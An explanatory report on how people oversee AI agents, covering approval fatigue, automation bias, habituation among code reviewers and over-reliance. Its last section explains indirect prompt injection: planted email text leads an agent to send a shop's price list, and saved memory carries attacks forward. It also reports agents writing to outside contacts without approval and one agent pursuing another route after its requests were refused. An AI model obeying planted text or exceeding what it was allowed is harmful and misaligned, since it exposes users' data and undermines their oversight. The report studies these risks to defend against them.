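# Over-reliance on AI Agents, Their Security Risks, and Whether Human Oversight Helps

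## What is an autonomous AI agent, and what does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

An AI agent is a language model that plans a series of actions towards a goal and carries them out using connected tools. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces an answer, an agent can search a mailbox, run a program, edit files or place an order, choosing each step based on the result of the last. So far agents have changed software development most, but by late 2026 they had also reached ordinary consumers. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called dots, to Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an agent that notices a price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

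That last condition puts a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve, or can stop, what the agent does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three earlier uses. In aviation, the human was there to prevent harm; in autonomous weapons, to authorise the consequential act; and in machine learning, to provide corrections that became training data. With an agent, all of these jobs tend to fall to the user, who also has their own work to do.

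### Sorting an inbox and paying an invoice

A shop owner might ask an agent to sort the unread mail and pay the electrician. The agent's model first writes a plan, perhaps to list the unread messages, group them, find the invoice, compare it with the quote, pay it and report back. It then makes a tool call, which is one action through connected software, such as a search of the mailbox. The mail program returns the results as text. The model reads that text alongside the goal and the plan, then picks the next call. This loop repeats until the model judges the goal reached or gets stuck, so even this small errand may take dozens of mostly routine calls.

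Along the way, the agent settles questions that the owner never thought about, such as which of two versions of the invoice is valid, or whether to pay a bill that is £40 above the quote. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, describes this as handing over discretion as well as action. It uses the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does. An error can occur when the model turns the goal into a plan (it plans to pay every open invoice, including ones in dispute) or when it carries out the plan (it pays the right bill twice).

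The owner could step in at several points, each with its own blind spot:

| Point in the task | What the owner can do there | What the owner can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before handing over the goal | Limit the agent to one mail account; cap what it may spend | Failures that nobody foresaw |
| When the plan is ready | Strike out or change a step | Details that the plan leaves out, such as the account number |
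| Before a tool call | Allow or refuse that one action, through an approval prompt | How the action fits with the steps around it |
| While the agent works | Follow the log and halt the run | Whatever happens while the owner looks away |
| After the result | Correct the sorting; try to get the money back | The moment when stopping the payment was still possible |

The timing of human approval matters. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a single call, and that if an agent does something irreversible before it asks, "the interaction is notification rather than control".

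### How much the agent may do without asking

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it "to operate without user involvement". Autonomy is therefore a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from what the agent's tools allow it to do. A program that runs all day unsupervised but can only use a calculator has high autonomy, though it can do very little.

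*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of this kind back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for operating undersea equipment remotely. Feng and colleagues use five levels, each named after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. In actual products, the choice is usually between three settings.

The strictest way to keep a human in the loop is to have a person approve every action. The shop owner would answer a prompt for each search, each label and each draft reply. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to come fairly close to this. By default, it asked before it ran a command or modified a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

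In most arrangements, the user approves only some actions. The usual method is a set of rules. According to *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), the software first blocks any action covered by a "deny" rule, then allows any covered by an "allow" rule, and asks a person about the rest. The owner's agent might sort mail freely but stop for approval before it deletes, sends or pays. How often such an agent stops depends on its rules. Giri and Raina (2026) report in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* that Amazon's coding agent asked permission before 15.8% of its tool calls in a one-week sample of interactive command-line sessions.

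The loosest setting is to approve nothing. Kiro has a switch for it called "trust-all-tools". The owner learns what happened when the report arrives.

Designers of approval rules tend to decide which actions need a person's approval based on whether anyone can undo the action and how much damage a mistake would do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a scale that combines the two. A reversible mistake inside the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores 0. Deleting rows from a live company database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Mitchell and colleagues list unauthorised payments, deleted files, exposure of private data and damage to critical systems among the harms they are concerned about. Harm to health belongs on that list, since a cancelled appointment or an altered patient record can hurt someone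 who was never asked to approve the action. Private data is hard to classify because reading mail looks harmless, but once an agent has forwarded a customer's medical details to the wrong address, nobody can undo the disclosure.

Companies change which steps they leave to the user over time. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (January 2025) described a browsing agent that was meant to ask before sending an email or submitting an order, and that handed the browser back to the user for passwords and card details. By November 2026, OpenAI's agents, called dots, could shop with a payment token that stands in for the card. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the user still reviews the items and the total, picks the card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan, but that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

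### What overseeing an agent involves

Approval prompts are only one part of human oversight. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they kept coding agents in check. Twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, so the sample is narrow, and the tools have improved since. The study is still one of the few accounts of how people oversee agents when nobody has told them how. It identified four forms of oversight.

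Developers did some of the work before the task began, by setting limits. One maintained a list of things the agent must never delete, while another admitted to just using the default configuration. Developers then drafted a plan with the agent, split the job into pieces small enough to test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial code themselves because the agent was not succeeding. Similarly, the shop owner could say in advance which of the two invoices is valid.

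The developers rarely watched an agent as it worked. When they did, they skimmed or relied on rough cues, such as a run taking too long. Catching a problem midway did not help much. One developer found that a redirected agent would not get back on track, and had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start over. The developers put far more effort into reviewing the work afterwards, though how much depended on the stakes. One read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Review was slow because the developers had not written the code and had to go through it again after every fix.

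This finding is somewhat worrying for anyone who relies on approval prompts, because Passi and Singh treat mandatory approval points as part of live monitoring, the form of oversight these developers practised least. The developers were experienced users, so a shop owner is unlikely to be more diligent.

Passi and Singh name four conditions necessary for any of this work to succeed. The user needs adequate knowledge of what the agent can do and where it tends to fail. The user also needs to observe the agent's steps and assumptions as well as its final output. The third condition is control, which lets the user direct the agent in ways that matter, for instance by restricting its access to data or requiring confirmation for payments. Finally, the user needs to be able to pause, correct or reverse the agent's work before an error grows.

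Intervention depends on the other three. If the owner does not know that the agent sometimes misreads scanned invoices, or cannot see which account number it took from the scan, they have little basis for deciding whether to approve a payment when prompted. Passi and Singh argue that builders nonetheless put most of their effort into intervention, because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what an agent has done. The raw record is no substitute for such an account. In a case they cite, a system of five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a single question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Anyone checking how the system reached its answer would have had to read 7,230 words.

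A human can therefore be in the loop on paper but have no effect. The European Union's data protection supervisor took the same view of automated decisions in general, warning that adding a human does not in itself ensure better outcomes and should not serve to deflect accountability (EDPS, 2025). Passi and Singh worry that the user becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who is likely to be blamed for a failure but has little ability to prevent it.

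### How to tell whether oversight works

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, call oversight effective if it reliably reduces the risks of using the system. They analyze the overseer's job with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people pick out a faint signal from noise. Two measures of a reviewer's performance are the catch rate, which is the share of dangerous or faulty actions the reviewer stops, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound actions the reviewer stops by mistake.

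Neither number is enough alone. A reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate and a useless agent. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the method to tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, warns that a test that scores only hits "rewards suspicion". It uses the standard measure of sensitivity, which combines the two rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

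Here H is the catch rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into the matching point on a bell curve. A reviewer who stops good and bad actions at the same rate scores zero, no matter how many they stop. The score rises as the reviewer gets better at telling good actions from bad ones.

Companies can read the approval rate from their logs, but it doesn't measure how well a reviewer tells dangerous actions from harmless ones. Suppose Ana and Ben each answer 1,000 approval prompts, of which ten are dangerous. Ana reads them all and refuses the ten dangerous actions, plus 20 harmless ones that look odd. Ben reads none and refuses 30 at random. Both approve 97% of the prompts, but Ana catches 100% of the dangerous actions and Ben catches 3% on average. Her d′ is about 3.7 (after a small correction, since z of 100% is infinite) and his is zero.

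Users approved 97.1% of Kiro's requests in the sampled week, and Anthropic reports 97% for Claude Code. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex, though it grants that most of the prompts were probably for safe commands. The suspicion is reasonable, but a high approval rate cannot confirm it or rule it out, because nobody knows how many of the approved actions should have been refused.

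To find out whether a person is really checking an agent's actions, somebody has to plant actions known to be dangerous. In an Anthropic study with paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command, made sure that nothing harmful could run, and recorded whether the tester allowed the command. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends a similar test with harmless but materially wrong proposals, alongside records of how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. Review time alone is weak evidence. A half-second approval of a long payment request suggests that nobody read it, but a four-minute approval may only mean that the reviewer was doing something else. People's own impressions of how well they checked are not much better. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment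 with 36 participants, separates how well people believe they checked, what checking they did, and whether that checking could have exposed the error. It finds that none of its proxies alone shows whether a person is truly overseeing an agent.

With these distinctions, we can define over-reliance as accepting an AI system's work or actions more often than its reliability warrants. If an agent is right nine times in ten and its errors do serious harm, accepting all of its output is over-reliance. Trusting a system a great deal is sensible if it is reliable enough. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows how to measure the difference for advice, by taking the cases where a person's initial decision disagreed with the AI's recommendation and comparing how often people accepted correct recommendations with how often they accepted wrong ones. Over-reliance can also occur with less autonomous systems.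 *Defining AI Agents* (2026) links it to level 1 of an autonomy scale by Morris and colleagues, one level below AI as a consultant.

### Two risks, and how they combine

The first risk is that the user stops checking the agent's actions. One cause is approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many prompts. Another is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system even when it is wrong. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* observes that if approvals are a formality, the agent's real autonomy is higher than its configuration indicates. For example, if an owner approves every payment without reading it, the agent can in effect make payments without approval.

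The other risk is that an attacker turns the agent against its user, mainly through indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email from a stranger. This can lead to stolen data or a fraudulent payment.

An attack on an agent that asks for approval before acting succeeds only if the agent proposes the harmful action and the person approves it. If attackers sway the agent in 5% of attempts and the user catches 90% of the resulting actions, about one attempt in 200 succeeds. If the catch rate falls to 10%, nine in 200 succeed, even though the agent hasn't changed. The agent could ask about more actions, but more prompts also tire the person who answers them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical guards, one that sends its reviewer five actions a day and one that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth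 routine request, the busier reviewer is primed to keep clicking "Approve" and lets a later malicious action through.

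## How much do users hand over to agents, and why do they stop checking?

The most complete public data on how people supervise agents comes from Anthropic, which collects it from Claude Code and published an analysis of millions of interactions in February 2026. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of their sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. In the longest runs, the agent worked for more than forty minutes without stopping, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

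Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with about 5% for new users. Digital Watch interprets this as people learning when to step in as their trust grows. Part of the rise could also come from turning off the approval prompts. A user who approves every action can refuse at the prompt and has little need to interrupt, while a user who has turned the prompts off has no other way to stop the agent. Anthropic cautions, in a text reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that because Claude Code asked about each action by default, some users may have turned the prompts off simply to give it the independence they preferred.

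A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looked at which decisions people hand over. A model read about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and attributed each meaningful decision to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done. They made only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

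People who knew their subject handed over more work to agents. An expert's instruction led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with about five actions and 600 words for a novice's. Heavy delegation is therefore not in itself a sign of carelessness.

### From approving actions to switching the prompts off

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they are willing to say no. Users see a plan before the work begins, and it concerns things they have opinions about, whereas a permission prompt interrupts the work for approval of one technical step. Rejecting a plan often just means preferring another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch problems.

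The 97% covers only the prompts that people still see. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts bypassed. It also reported that 62% of users had at some point either used this bypass mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule to allow some shell commands without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules are very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program allows almost anything, because a Python program can read, change or delete whatever the user can.

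Anthropic published these figures to justify a new default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans started in "auto mode", where an automated reviewer checks actions instead of the user. On 22 October it announced the same default for most Claude apps. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Many users now have to change a setting to get the approval prompts that were on by default before August, so future usage figures will be weaker evidence of what people choose.

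Even a diligent user could not read everything their agents produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Non-technical employees would have needed half their work week to read all their agents' output. Anthropic is an extreme case because it has organised its work around its own agents, but anyone who runs several agents at once will face a similar imbalance.

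### Why people approve without reading

Nobody reads everything because there is too much to read, but volume doesn't explain why a person approves the one request on the screen without reading it. Research on automation describes several mechanisms, which often occur together but have different causes.

Automation bias affects what people do with a recommendation. In a related effect called anchoring, people who see the AI's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it.

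The clearest evidence of such deference comes from a randomised trial, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, in which Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts to work through a dataset with a coding agent and recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. The analysts faced four analytical choices along the way, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The analysts didn't know this. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The options the agent favoured had a weaker effect on the final recommendation, about 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069).

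Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Experts can therefore let an agent settle most of an analysis and then describe the reasoning as theirs. This isn't strictly automation bias, because both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake.

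Complacency affects whether people check at all, because users monitor a system less after it has worked well many times. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 31.8% of respondents said they oversaw an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. This is understandable if dangerous prompts are rare. For example, if one prompt in a thousand is dangerous and reading a prompt properly takes 20 seconds, a user spends about five and a half hours reading for each dangerous command and may go weeks without finding one. Whether that time is justified depends on what the command would have destroyed, which users can't learn from their own experience until something goes wrong.

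Habituation is a weaker response to something that keeps repeating. Earlier research found it with browser warnings and security dialogues, which people learn to dismiss without taking them in. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of the practitioners who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is higher. One developer had worried about permissions at first, but the requests all looked alike and "after that, I stopped caring". In Anthropic's experiment, the 1,053 testers caught fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had already answered.

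Complacency and habituation both grow with experience and are easy to confuse, but they should respond to different remedies. Complacency depends on the agent's record, so a visible failure should reduce it. Users could become habituated even to an unreliable agent's prompts if the prompts look similar enough, because habituation depends on repetition. Approval fatigue adds tiredness and hurry to both. One developer complained to Salerno and colleagues that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a fast tool. Another described having three hours to deliver some code and deciding to test and ship it without reading any of it.

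The last mechanism is the loss of situation awareness, a person's understanding of what is happening in the system and what it implies. Someone who writes a program knows why each part is there, but someone who returns to an agent after forty minutes and sees a request to delete a folder may not know what the folder holds, why the agent created it or what depends on it. Without that knowledge, they could read the request carefully and still be unable to judge it. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues spent "quite a bit of time" working out code that an agent had written, just to make a very small change, something like a font size. Keeping track is harder when agents delegate work to other agents. A practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that users cannot really perceive what these sub-agents are doing or what instructions they have.

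Much of this is an old problem. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation" in a paper on industrial systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses the skill and awareness needed to take over. The operator is then least prepared for the rare emergencies that are the reason for having an operator.

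Bainbridge's analysis mostly applies to agents, but her operator has too little to do because the system seldom needs help, while a user who answers a hundred prompts a day has too much. Habituation to prompts is therefore a different problem from the one she described. When a company removes the prompts, it relieves the user's fatigue but puts the user in the same position as Bainbridge's operator.

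### Reviewers of agents' code approve more and comment less

Most of the evidence so far comes from company logs or self-reports. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, instead used public records to follow individual reviewers on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Agents there submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that someone reviews before they join the shared code. The researchers studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents during about seven months of 2025. The agents were mainly GitHub Copilot, Devin, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor.

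They first split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the 400 reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change. The researchers then pooled all the reviews and sorted them into ten groups (deciles) by how much experience the reviewer had at the time:

| | Least experienced tenth | Most experienced tenth |
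|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The rise in approvals is more than twice as large here as between the two halves. The smaller figure is safer because both halves contain the same people. The most experienced tenth may come disproportionately from people who review agents' code constantly, and these people could differ from the others in ways unrelated to habituation.

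Yu and colleagues tested whether reviewers had become more lenient towards everyone by collecting 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 37.8% of the human submissions and 30.7% of the agents'. By June, approval of human work had fallen to 29.1%, and reviewers approved agents' work about ten percentage points more often. General leniency therefore cannot explain the change. However, the study compared whole groups. Only 26 reviewers had reviewed enough agent code in both periods to be compared individually, and there are few data on human code after June.

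Yu and colleagues think reflexive habituation fits their data best. Another explanation is that the agents' code improved and reviewers noticed, in which case they were right to approve it more often. All four agents received updates in 2025. The researchers acknowledge that they have no measure of code quality, so they try to rule out this explanation indirectly.

One of their arguments is that if better code caused the rise, the calendar date should predict approval. When the researchers fitted a model for each reviewer with both date and experience in it, experience predicted approval and the date added almost nothing. But the two are hard to separate, because a reviewer's experience grows as time passes and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews. Experience might also improve the code itself, since someone who has worked with an agent for months may write clearer instructions and set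 up the project so that the agent makes fewer mistakes.

Yu and colleagues rely mainly on the decline in comments. They reason that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agent would approve more but look just as hard, whereas these reviewers commented less, and those whose approvals rose most tended to cut their comments most. But a comment usually records a problem the reviewer found, so even a reviewer who reads every line would comment less if the code improved. A rational person who trusts an agent more also has reason to inspect its work less, as Yu and colleagues partly concede.

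The size of the pull requests barely changed, so reviewers weren't getting smaller jobs, but size is a poor guide to quality. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The researchers suspect that pull requests spent longer in a queue and that reviewers spent less time reading them, but the records include only the time each review arrived. When the researchers examined the agents separately, only Copilot's rise, of 9.1 percentage points, was clearly distinguishable from zero.

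The study shows that people changed how they reviewed agents' code in a way they did not with human-written code, but not that they let more bad code through. Even in the most experienced group, fewer than half the reviews ended in approval, compared with 97% for permission prompts. Telling habituation from justified trust would require counting the defects later found in approved code, or planting known defects and checking whether experienced reviewers missed more of them.

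### The shortcuts developers take

Developers who use agents talk fairly openly about not checking everything. The 17 developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in 2025 used several shortcuts to review finished work, each of which replaces a hard question with an easier one.

Many developers in the study judged the agent's work by its plan. If the plan looked sound, they assumed that the agent had followed it and that the result was about as good. "I don't care what it does in between", one developer said. This fits Anthropic's usage figures, in which people make most of the planning decisions and reject plans far more often than actions. Judging the plan is a sensible use of limited attention as long as the agent keeps to it. But another developer in the study had seen an agent make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it hours later and make a different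 one in another part.

Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Test results are much quicker to read than code, and one developer argued that with good enough tests nobody would need to look at the code. Several developers pointed out that this depends on the quality of the tests. A test covers only the cases its author thought of, and in some of these workflows the agent wrote the tests too.

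A third habit was to skim the agent's output, summary of changes or stated reasons, looking for anything odd. One developer compared the agent's work with its explanation and was satisfied when the two matched. This check can catch contradictions between the work and the explanation, but not mistakes that appear in both.

The interviewees trusted agents most where they knew least. One used a software library for the first time and accepted the agent's explanation of how it worked. Another shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Of the conditions for oversight that Passi and Singh set out, this developer had observation and control but lacked knowledge. Another interviewee gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement helps only if the two don't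 tend to make the same mistakes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can examine, not as laziness. That seems fair to the developers, who delegated relatively small tasks and often checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. But the shortcuts will do more harm as tasks grow, because a plan leaves out more of a long task than of a short one.

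Permission decisions follow a similar pattern. Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about them in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed and 20.6% said they approved by default (some gave more than one answer). They paid more attention when they expected danger. About three quarters looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests. Nearly all were more willing to let an agent read than change anything, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

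These priorities are reasonable, but they work only if the agent asks for permission and a dangerous request looks dangerous. The broad rules in Claude Code users' settings suggest that the agent often doesn't ask. Those settings come from a different group of people, so it is unknown how many of those who would "never" share sensitive data have such a rule. Still, an agent allowed to run any Python program can usually open every file its user can, without asking.

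Even after a user refuses a request, an agent may continue in another way. One practitioner refused several requests from an agent while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking and tried another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that a user who refuses one action may want to rule out the whole approach, and that current permission systems give them no good way to say so.

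### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that reliable oversight takes attention, situation awareness, critical judgement and knowledge of the work, and that people keep these abilities by using them. Someone who delegates to an agent has fewer occasions to look for evidence, compare approaches or build something from scratch, so these abilities weaken. In their view, the overseer is then least able to intervene when a rare failure happens.

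The next step in the argument is a feedback loop. Companies train and evaluate their models partly on how users respond to them. An alert overseer might withhold approval from a thin plan, but a tired one will approve it if it reads smoothly. If a company counts that approval as success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful oversight even harder. This can happen without any developer intending it, because the company wants careful approval but measures only whether users approve.

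The steps differ a good deal in how much evidence they have from agents themselves:

| Step in the argument | Evidence from people who use agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| People check less as they gain experience | Anthropic's usage data; the reviews studied by Yu and colleagues; self-reports to Salerno and colleagues | Research on security warnings and older automation |
| People lose track of what the system is doing | Interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues | Research on operators of automated systems since Bainbridge |
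| Skill and critical judgement weaken | Developers' accounts of their own experience | Studies of chatbots and other AI tools |
| Training on careless approvals makes agents harder to oversee | None | Studies of chatbots that flatter their users |

The first step is well supported as a description of what people do, though they may sometimes be right to check less. The evidence for the second comes from a few interviews, but these are consistent with decades of research on other machines, and there is no obvious reason agents should be an exception.

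The third step matters most to the claim but is much weaker. It requires a lasting loss of ability, not just a lapse of attention, and Mitchell and colleagues support it mostly with evidence about other kinds of AI. For example, they cite early evidence that people who write essays with a language model have lower brain connectivity. But anyone would expect people to put in less mental effort when a machine is helping, and this does not show that they have lost the ability to do the task alone. Evidence that professionals lose skill when they work with AI comes mainly from medicine.

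Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions offers some evidence on how much oversight would suffer if skill does decay. When a session ran into trouble, people whom the model rated as experts in the task still reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. That supports the idea that knowing the work helps people recover when a session goes wrong. The comparison is somewhat circular, though, because the model treated correcting the agent as one sign of expertise.

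Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a hypothesis. It builds on findings that users prefer chatbots that agree with them, and that these chatbots agree more than people do. A simpler version could arise without retraining. Some researchers have proposed permission systems that learn which requests to allow from a user's past decisions. Salerno and colleagues warn that a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. A system that learned from those approvals would keep allowing similar requests, even if the user had approved the earlier ones only because they were tired or rushed.

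Mitchell and colleagues consider three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust to them. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than less experienced ones, which is some evidence that people do adapt. But the rate would also be higher if experienced users had only swapped one way of stopping the agent for another.

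Mitchell and colleagues agree only in part that better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, will solve the problem. They note that an explanation also takes attention to read, can be wrong, and may anchor the reader to the agent's view. The survey of practitioners by Salerno and colleagues supports the point about attention. In it, 57.9% wanted a lasting record of what agents had done, yet 42.1% admitted that they sometimes skimmed or skipped the reasoning agents already show them, because they lacked time or energy or there was too much to read.

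The last objection is that agents will become so reliable that vigilance is unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that some failure is inevitable in systems flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs. A falling error rate does make it reasonable to check routine actions less. But by Bainbridge's argument, a more reliable agent may leave its user less prepared for rare and serious failures, because the user gets less practice at catching them.

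Only a long study could settle whether overseeing agents erodes the ability to oversee them. Researchers would have to follow the same people for months, periodically plant errors in the agents' work, and compare these people with colleagues who still did the work themselves. They would also need to test both groups when rested, since a loss of skill would otherwise be hard to distinguish from fatigue.

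## How does giving an agent more freedom make it less secure?

An agent can delete the wrong folder by mistake or because an attacker told it to. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. This requires no stolen password or access to the user's computer, and many agents constantly read text from strangers. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) note in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that OWASP, a software security organisation, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models.

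### Why planted text can pass for an order

A language model receives its input as one long sequence of text. When the shop owner asks an agent to summarise the morning's mail, the software around the model builds that sequence from the developer's standing instructions, the owner's request, a description of the available tools, a record of the steps so far and the text of the emails. The model then predicts, piece by piece, what should come next, and the prediction becomes a summary or a tool call. Any part of the sequence, including the emails, can affect that prediction. *When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) traces this weakness to the models' original purpose, which was to predict the next piece of text, not to tell trusted instructions from other text.

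The software labels the parts to show where the owner's request ends and an email begins. But the labels are in the same sequence as the text they mark, and the model respects them only through training. Developers train models to put the user's instructions above anything in an email, which makes a model unlikely to obey a stranger but doesn't rule it out. Older software, such as a database program, can receive a command and the data separately, so a customer name that looks like a command does no harm. A language model has no such separation, because it uses the same process to understand an email and to follow a request.

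Suppose that in one of the morning's emails, a stranger asks the agent for the shop's wholesale price list. The model should report the request to the owner. If it instead treats the request as part of the job, the agent finds the list, sends it and summarises the rest of the mail. Every tool has worked as intended, and the agent had permission to use each one.

Developers can't solve this by training the model to ignore every instruction in outside material, because an agent has to follow many of those instructions to be useful. For example, an invoice lists payment terms, a colleague emails to ask for a file, and a software project includes installation instructions.

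### A chatbot can only answer

If the owner pasted the same email into a chatbot with no connected tools, the worst result would be a bad summary. The chatbot couldn't access the price list or send it. The owner would also read the answer before anything happened, and might find it odd.

To leak the price list, the agent needs access to private data, contact with outside content and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. For example, the agent can't leak a list it can't open, and it won't see the stranger's text if it reads only the owner's files. But an agent that can read outside text and take actions could still delete files or place a bad order, even without seeing any private data. Access to private data, contact with outside content and the ability to act are also what make an agent useful.

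In tests, the same model was easier to attack in some settings than in others. OpenAI found that direct attacks in chat seldom worked on its GPT-5.6 model, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, vary even more. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, while a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards.

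Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's autonomy from what its tools allow it to do. Better tools and wider access increase the harm that planted text can cause, while greater autonomy removes chances for a person to stop that harm. Users often grant both together, since an agent that can do more is also more tempting to leave unsupervised.

### What widens the damage

An agent often works with its user's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open accounts. An attacker who takes over the agent can then reach whatever the user can. If the shop owner's agent needs only one mailbox but also has access to the shared drive and the accounting system, one malicious email puts all three at risk. The standard remedy is least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. People tend to grant more because each missing permission interrupts the work. The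 broad rules that many Claude Code users have written avoid many permission prompts but remove most of this protection.

A vague assignment can have a similar effect without an attacker. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email contained two requests. The agent was allowed to do one, such as opening a ticket, but the other required writing to an outside contact, which the user had not approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the contact 6% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 34%, and the older GPT-5.2 65%. When the user added one sentence saying that external messages needed their sign-off, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two models. However, the user has to think of adding this instruction beforehand.

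Long-term memory can make an attack outlast the task in which it began. If an attacker plants text in an email and the agent saves it in its notes, the agent may act on that text weeks after the email arrived. The owner would then find nothing suspicious in the mail from the day the agent acted.

Memory also helps an agent recognise an unusual request. In another experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, a user delegated one kind of task and the sender then asked for something outside it. Without any history, the three models carried out between 29.9% and 36.2% of these requests. After the agents had seen up to ten legitimate requests, the rate fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only to about 24% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4. The history gave the agents evidence of what the user had meant to allow, so an attacker who can influence that history could make a harmful request look normal.

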